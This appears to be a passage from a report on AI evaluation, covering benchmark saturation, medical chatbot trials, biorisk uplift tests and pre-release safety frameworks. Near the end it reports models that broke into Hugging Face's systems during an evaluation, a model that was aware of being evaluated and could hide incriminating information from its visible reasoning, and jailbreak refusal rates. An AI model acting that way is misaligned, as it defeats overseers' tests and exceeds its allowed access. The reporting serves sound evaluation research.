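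Their model also implies that private organisations will spend too little on good benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that spending I on a benchmark's quality produces a total benefit of 20√I. The total benefit minus the cost is greatest at I = 100. If the organisation building the benchmark receives only half the benefit, it will maximise 10√I − I instead, and spend 25. In the model, companies also have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards whatever their own systems do well.

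Esposito and Zhang measured something much narrower: the pay of over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a recruitment platform. These people earned about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. So difficult evaluation work costs more, but the data do not show that its price rises as models improve, or that anyone underinvests in benchmarks or captures them.

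Most benchmarks leave out what Barres and colleagues call organisational difficulty. In their example, a personnel officer has to determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement and several people, some of whom disagree or may not share what they know. The researchers checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of this difficulty, such as scattered information and limits on who may decide.

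Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) had any of the six features in their tasks or scoring, according to their papers, and 81 (16%) reported separate results for one. The share with at least one feature rose from 2% (1 in 49) before 2023 to 33% in 2026, so the gap is narrowing. An AI model classified the benchmarks from the papers alone and would have missed anything they didn't describe. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, and could gain from demand for more elaborate tests.

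The count is a measurement, but Barres and colleagues are making an argument when they suggest that organisational difficulty helps explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. They offer this as one of several possible explanations. Some direct support comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service test that one of them helped to build, where models did substantially worse when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone.

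Barres and colleagues also found 523 conference papers on benchmarks that concern organisations or games, and 77% of these had at least one of the features. Conferences accept such work, but it is much less common among the benchmarks that companies report, public indices track and conferences honour. If publication were the main obstacle, there would probably be few of these papers, so the rewards that come after publication may matter more.

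### How saturation shortens a benchmark's useful life

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them chosen because developers or other researchers used them widely. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. To measure this, they take the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's, divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R, and compute

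saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and near 0 when the gap is comparatively large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would make their scores look extremely precise under ordinary statistics. To stop these benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For example, on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the best model might score 90% and the fifth-best 88%. With the square root, the uncertainty is about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions,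 the uncertainty is 0.44 points, R is 4.5 and the index is practically 0.

When they checked this, the benchmarks' order from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore better supported than the headline number. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all scored 30% would get the same rating as one that five models had mastered. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the first case stagnation.

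About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but in a joint analysis, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, which gives larger tests less uncertainty. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

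The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices or similar closed formats, which are easier to score, were about as saturated as the 31 with open-ended answers. Replacing multiple choice with free text may therefore make a test more realistic, but that change alone is not a reason to expect the test to saturate more slowly.

Saturation can also be useful. If five models have all mastered grade-school mathematics, a buyer who needs only that can choose the cheapest. But the saturated scores don't help someone who needs to know which model will do best at something harder.

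### Medical exams and medical advice

Medicine has ready-made exams with agreed answers, and AI models reached very high scores on them some years ago. Researchers still compare models on such questions, as Freyer, Glauert and colleagues did in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). But the decisions at stake have changed. Companies now offer chatbots to the public for health advice, health services are considering them as a first point of contact, and someone with chest pain has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

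Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led a randomised trial at Oxford that came closer to these decisions. The researchers recruited 1,298 people, chosen to represent UK adults, and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. One involved a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

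When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but recommended a suitable next step only 56.3% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose correct actions about as often but identified conditions more accurately, with more than 40% correct among those who used search tools, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

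For a health service, the comparison with the control group is more useful than the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%, which has attracted the most attention. The higher score came from models reading perfect case notes, which a service can't expect from patients. The service can choose whether to recommend a chatbot to people who would otherwise search the web, and in this trial that would not have improved their decisions. Even when the models were tested without human users, their near-perfect score for naming conditions was a poor guide to how often they recommended the right action.

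Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, attribute the failures partly to people, who often did not know which facts the model needed, and partly to the models, which mixed good advice with bad. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One, who wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever, got the correct advice to seek help at once. The other, who called it a terrible headache, got a suggestion to rest in a dark room.

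These were leading models in late 2024, but they were more than a year old when the trial appeared in a journal in February 2026 and are about two years old now. An exam avoids this delay because a developer can run it on the day a new model is ready. The trial's participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or worse.

Newer studies cover parts of the problem. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They randomly assigned each user one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate at including the right diagnosis in a list of five. Clinicians who read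 the same transcripts did worse than the AI, though they could not ask questions.

This suggests that developers can fix part of what went wrong at Oxford by having the model ask for missing facts. It does not show that people would make better decisions, because the researchers scored the AI's list rather than what users did next, and had no comparison group without AI.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found that newer chatbots still tend to give advice before asking questions. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message, and ran each on three models in July 2026. In one case, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply contained home-care advice before the patient had answered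 any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask first reduced that count to 0. Four hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is.

### How the answer format changes a medical score

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how easy scoring can affect a result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reported that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and could not ask questions.

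Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from four written cases, each in 16 variations. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested other leading models. In an asthma emergency they wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 multiple-choice attempts and in all 25 free-text attempts. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

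Free text does not necessarily give the true score, since their second experiment had the opposite result. They ran the original study's 60 cases on six models. On the four emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original letter format and in 50% with patient-style messages and free text. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no letter for that, so the graders recorded it as C, which means within 24 to 48 hours.

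An asthmatic who follows advice to see a doctor today may or may not be safe, depending on how long they wait. Requiring the model to answer with a letter makes scoring easy but may change what it recommends. Free text preserves the recommendation, but someone then has to decide which letter it matches. Neither version includes the patient's next message, although 60% of the free-text answers asked patients for more information or told them to seek more urgent care if they noticed certain signs.

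### When a cheap test can stand in for a costly one

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, probably because larger and better-trained models improve at many things at once. This correlation is the best argument for easy-to-score tests. If a multiple-choice exam ranks models in nearly the same order as a panel of doctors would, a developer has little reason to pay the doctors for every evaluation.

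How far this goes depends on how different the models are. Suppose that across many old and new models, scores on a cheap test and a costly one both have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Their correlation is 0.9, where 1 would mean that each score predicts the other perfectly. The cheap score then predicts the costly one with a typical error of

20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7 points

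If one model leads another by 40 points on the cheap test, its expected lead on the costly test is 0.9 × 40, or 36 points. The typical error in that difference is √2 × 8.7, or about 12.3 points, so the first model will almost certainly win on the costly test too. If it leads by only 4 points on the cheap test, its expected lead on the costly test is 3.6 points, and the chance that it is the better model there is about 61%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

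Leading models are often only a few points apart. If their scores on the easy-to-score test have a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 20, the correlation between the two tests within that group drops from 0.9 to about 0.38, although neither test has changed. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results, for example, the two models with the highest scores in the original letter format, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Instant, had the two lowest scores when they answered patient-style messages in free text. The differences were small enough for chance to explain some of this, but a buyer who picked the top model by its letter-format score would have had no good basis for the choice.

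A test that is easy to run is good enough for rejecting clearly weak models, following general progress over several years or noticing that a training run has gone wrong. It can also help a developer decide which few models to put through a test that takes more work. An easy test is enough for these decisions because they involve large differences, or mistakes that someone can correct later.

It is much less useful when the decision depends on how well a model does in absolute terms. If every model scored exactly 60 points lower with real users than it did alone, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, and the exam would rank the models correctly. A health service could use the exam to find the best of the three Oxford models and still recommend something no better than a search engine.

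An exam also can't help developers with choices that leave the underlying model the same. All five versions of Breda and colleagues' agent ran on Gemini, so Gemini's exam score would have been the same for each. Yet whether the agent interviewed people, which the developer could change, made a large difference to its accuracy.

Goodhart's law applies here too, so the correlation may weaken once developers aim at the test that is easier to run. They can check for this by running the harder-to-run test on a few new models each year and seeing whether the easier test's scores still predict the results. This check is often impossible for effects on society because the harder-to-run test doesn't exist.

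## Biological risk: from written tests to laboratory trials

Before releasing a model, an AI company has to decide whether the model could help an untrained person cause serious biological harm, and so whether it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic requires particular safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. These systems use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so a company has a reason not to apply them to every model.

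Evaluators rely on proxies because nobody can safely test the outcome itself. Computer-marked written questions are the cheapest proxy to run. The most direct so far is a trial in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Written questions for the model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. The test uses this format because a computer can score it and other researchers can easily use it, for instance to test methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Because the most sensitive information could help attackers, the test asks about related knowledge instead.

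According to WMDP's makers, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But a high score doesn't show that a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A low score could therefore support a release with ordinary safeguards, but a high score doesn't settle the decision. Leading models soon had high scores. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found WMDP largely saturated and thought that many of its questions resembled those in a science quiz.

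The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in 2025, is closer to laboratory practice. Its 279 questions are about solving problems that come up in experiments, and SecureBio tried to write ones that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Test-takers earn a point only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the cost of the VCT at about $0.4 million.

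Anthropic used the experts' average score on the VCT as its warning level. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its previous model had already passed that level, so the company described the test as saturated. The VCT could still tell models apart. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4% and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's 2026 evaluations. But both scores are far above the experts' average, so neither can rule out the danger, and it is unclear what score would show that the danger is real.

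Developers still report VCT scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers the 107 questions that do not require images.

### Written trials with people

A model's score does not show what an untrained person could do with its answers. Uplift studies address this by comparing what people achieve with and without an AI model. Anthropic argued that the people without AI should have internet access, because it is the easiest alternative to get, and ran several trials this way.

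In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares Anthropic with six other AI companies, lists no such trial for the other six.

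The group without AI scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to a summary in *Primers • Claude 4*. The second score is about 2.5 times the first. Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times, which would have meant a score of 70%. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true scores were 38% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.3, and if they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. The trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below the limit.

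Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to a little over 17%.

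Only ten of the novices took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did programming tasks. On one of these, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people with AI did no better than people without it. This may mean that much of AI's help comes from finding the right source, although Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

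These results are stronger evidence than a model's own score, because they show that people with little training can get useful answers from a model. Anyone who concludes from them that the model needs stronger safeguards must still assume that the same people could put those answers into practice in a laboratory.

### Deciding without an answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Anthropic explained that its policy also requires these safeguards for a model that it has not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold.

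The test results were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the warning level of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. But it did clearly better than that model on longer virology tasks, and it came close to the limit in the planning trial. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger.

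Under this policy, proof that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would have led to the same safeguards as uncertainty did. Only a reassuring result could have changed the choice, and perhaps not even that, because Anthropic had decided after releasing its previous model to protect its next most advanced one even if the need had not yet been shown, partly to practise before the safeguards became essential. The tests probably mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model evaluated at the same time. People who used it in the planning trial scored only 1.7 times as high as those without AI, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

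Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards to Opus 4 largely justified. That seems right, because the safeguards use some computing power and wrongly block some questions, while leaving a dangerous model without them could lead to many deaths. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards, and said it might do so if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. However, a company that can act before it knows whether a model is dangerous has less reason to pay for studies to find out, though Anthropic did fund longer studies of laboratory skills.

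### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no instructions, and worked on five benign tasks that stand in for skills a dangerous project might require.

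The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous answers switched off. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). The AI group also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

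Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So a large effect is unlikely, but the results are compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the people who ran it. METR gives a higher figure, $2.9 million, for LAB-Bench, another set of written biology questions. Time and staff were bigger obstacles than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. A developer can also rerun a finished written test on every new model, while each new trial needs another group of people and several more weeks.

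### Why high written scores did not carry over

The same generation of models that outperformed most virologists on the VCT made little measurable difference to whether participants finished the laboratory work. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a novice may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found a similar gap between models on their own and people using them. Zhang and colleagues found that in biology, too, the best model alone usually scored higher than novices using AI.

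In the laboratory trial, forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the one core task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them things that text did not.

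Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They examined one core task that begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on part look very hard.

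But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of these were correct. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice about the earlier step, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

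The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case for relying on hands-on skill as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, 2026), an expert argument rather than a trial, makes the broader claim that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

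### How a laboratory trial can mislead

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A company would therefore be seriously mistaken to read "no significant difference" as "no uplift".

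The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate parts, so success would not show that someone could complete a whole project alone. But participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help or study at home. A determined person might have more time and stronger motivation. The trial also studied only novices. METR warns that trials with experts, who might use AI to develop new threats, will be much harder to design and staff.

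Trial results also arrive late. AI companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. Participants had been able to use Opus 4, so the trial helped to answer the question Anthropic had faced, but by then companies were making decisions about newer models.

METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the written tests, which developers could continue to run on each model. A company could tighten its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than the written tests had indicated. This only works if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the company can change the safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people can download and keep.

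More recent company evidence still comes mostly from tests without laboratory work. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in written virology plans, compared with 6.6 for people who used Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. People who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than with its successor, so differences of about one error may be due to chance. In a separate trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

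In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. Raw data are messier than the figures in scientific papers, so these tasks should be a better proxy for laboratory work. But they test AI agents rather than the novices those agents might help.

Anthropic said in 2026 that it treats Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new kinds. It has kept its stronger safeguards, applying the same protections to Opus 5 as to an earlier model.

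### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have tried to estimate the harm that these tests only approximate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to surpass human performance on the virology test until after 2030, but according to an article on the website Wish Pittsburgh, it had already done so.

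Taken literally, these answers imply a risk nearer to 1.5% than 0.3%. Yet when FRI asked 77 other people a similar question before the laboratory results came out, the median was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two groups may simply have differed, but people may also give a high test score less weight after seeing it than they expected to.

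The second group also predicted how many novices would complete the core laboratory tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So forecasters underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The superforecasters came closest, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

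A future trial with a different result could matter more. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median estimate was 0.7%. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with bad advice that newer models no longer give.

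*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into expected harm. In one scenario, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the analysis equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends as much on how bad an epidemic would be as on how much AI helps. Experts and superforecasters who reviewed the analysis gave similar median estimates, but with great uncertainty.

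A company choosing safeguards also needs to know how much they would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives an expert estimate of the risk as 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. An AI company controls only the first measure, and it cannot tell from the combined estimate how much that measure would reduce the risk alone.

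## Safety tests before a model's release

AI companies also test new models for other dangers, such as the ability to break into computer systems or a tendency to deceive users. Several companies have published safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will act if a model reaches a capability threshold. These commitments should make the tests decision-relevant, but only if someone can tell from the results whether a model has reached the threshold.

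### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

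A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI can't let a model attack real banks and power stations to find out whether it could, so it has to rely on proxies. OpenAI itself decides what score on a proxy would indicate the dangerous ability and which safeguards would be enough. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, but describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires.

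### Reports that did not say what danger would look like

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified concluding that their models were not too dangerous. The companies published many scores, which often looked high, but usually did not explain why these scores indicated safety or which scores would have indicated danger.

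OpenAI, for example, said its models lacked dangerous hacking ability partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Yet its Deep Research agent solved 70% of the professional-level challenges without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what score would show a dangerous ability, so readers could not tell whether 70% was a warning, as it would be if the threshold were 60%, or fairly reassuring, as it would be if the threshold were 90%. OpenAI could also have drawn the same conclusion about a later model that scored 85%.

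OpenAI also said that its models could not complete realistic attacks on simulated networks unless someone gave them the solution code. This is a better reason, because a model that fails at every realistic attack is probably some way from the threshold. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was less informative. Anthropic called network challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

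Low scores can also mislead if testers don't draw out what the model can do. On one set of hacking tests, Meta reported a score of 5% for a model, and other researchers later got the same model to score 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's test could not have shown that.

The number of attempts matters as well. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

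1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Binksmith and colleagues had good reason to reject a best-of-five score for programming. In hacking, however, an attacker can often tell at once when an attempt has worked, so a test that allows only one attempt may understate the danger.

One reader defended the companies' high standards for declaring a model dangerous, arguing that the tests of the time did not require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model could do very well on them and still be of little use in a real attack. This may justify setting a high danger level, but it does not justify leaving the level out of the report. Stein-Perlman thought that better testing would cost more, but that companies could easily explain how they interpret results and what would change their minds. Companies are therefore more likely to omit the danger level because publishing it would limit their later decisions than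 because of the cost.

### The first Critical rating

In early August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to SecurityBrief Asia. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so.

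OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This answers part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. A company that acts when it cannot rule out danger doesn't need to know the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI named the threshold, gave a rating and took the kind of action it had promised. But it released the model less than four weeks after its first warning, so safety depended heavily on whether the new safeguards were good enough.

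The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent chance of success, someone who made five requests would have a 36% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and a 93% chance from Sol. These figures are not forecasts, because real attackers learn from their failures and OpenAI may stop them before the fifth attempt, but they show that a large improvement can still leave a substantial risk. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on what an attacker could do with the answers and what other protections there are.

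OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules to finish a difficult task. The testers placed forbidden targets, called honeypots, within the model's reach. Astra stayed within its assigned task, while Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of comparable tests. But Transformer reports, citing the system card (the safety report OpenAI published with the model), that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could hide incriminating information from its visible reasoning. A better score on this test would not show whether a model respects limits or has recognised the honeypot, because either kind of model would leave it alone.

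OpenAI's 2026 reports are clearer than its earlier ones about dangerous abilities, but it is still hard to know what a good result on an alignment test means. Anthropic was open that year about Cybench's saturation, but it had worded one of its thresholds loosely.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's caution came from the tests. Earlier that summer, during a safety evaluation, some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both this incident and the preliminary hacking results as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, measures one would expect after a break-in. Some people who work on AI safety think that incidents and demonstrations generally prompt more action than evaluations.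 The Astra case doesn't refute this view, because the incident and the worrying results came within weeks of each other.

### Harmless tests and alarming ones

Some critics think developers and evaluators prefer tests that cannot interfere with a launch. A developer can choose tests with no stated danger level, and an evaluator who depends on the developer for access has a reason not to insist on tests that could delay the launch.

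In 2026 one critic extended this into a case against all outside evaluation. An evaluation prevents harm only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and the critic argued that no regulation required this. The critic also knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release. Worse, in the critic's view, evaluators have taken on a burden of proof that belongs to the companies. A company can go ahead unless outsiders show that its model is dangerous, but the critic thinks the company should have to show that its research will not cause a catastrophe. The critic advises a campaign group and invites donors to support it instead of evaluators. This is a reason for caution, though it does not refute the argument.

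Several people replied by pointing to laws in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea, and one said that evaluators' work had often helped to get such laws passed. Legislators can more easily require a test if somebody already knows how to run it. The United States did not require drug companies to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. The public already had the burden of proof, since companies may generally sell what no law forbids.

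The replies make a good case that evaluations can help make regulation possible. They are weaker on the complaint about consequences, because a country's AI law may not require anyone to withhold a model that does badly on a particular test.

Leicht describes nearly the opposite incentive in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, arguing that evaluators are rewarded for alarming results, especially about capabilities (what a model can do) rather than propensities (what it is likely to do). A headline that a model "could" deceive its users is almost as effective when the model does so in 1% of cases as when it does so in 50%, so evaluators gain little attention from careful work on how often it happens. Developers benefit too, because evidence that a model can plan a deception or find security flaws also suggests that the product is powerful.

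Readers can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. If testers instruct a model to pursue a goal by any means and it deceives them, people who were already worried will conclude that it can deceive, while sceptics will answer that the testers had in effect told it to.

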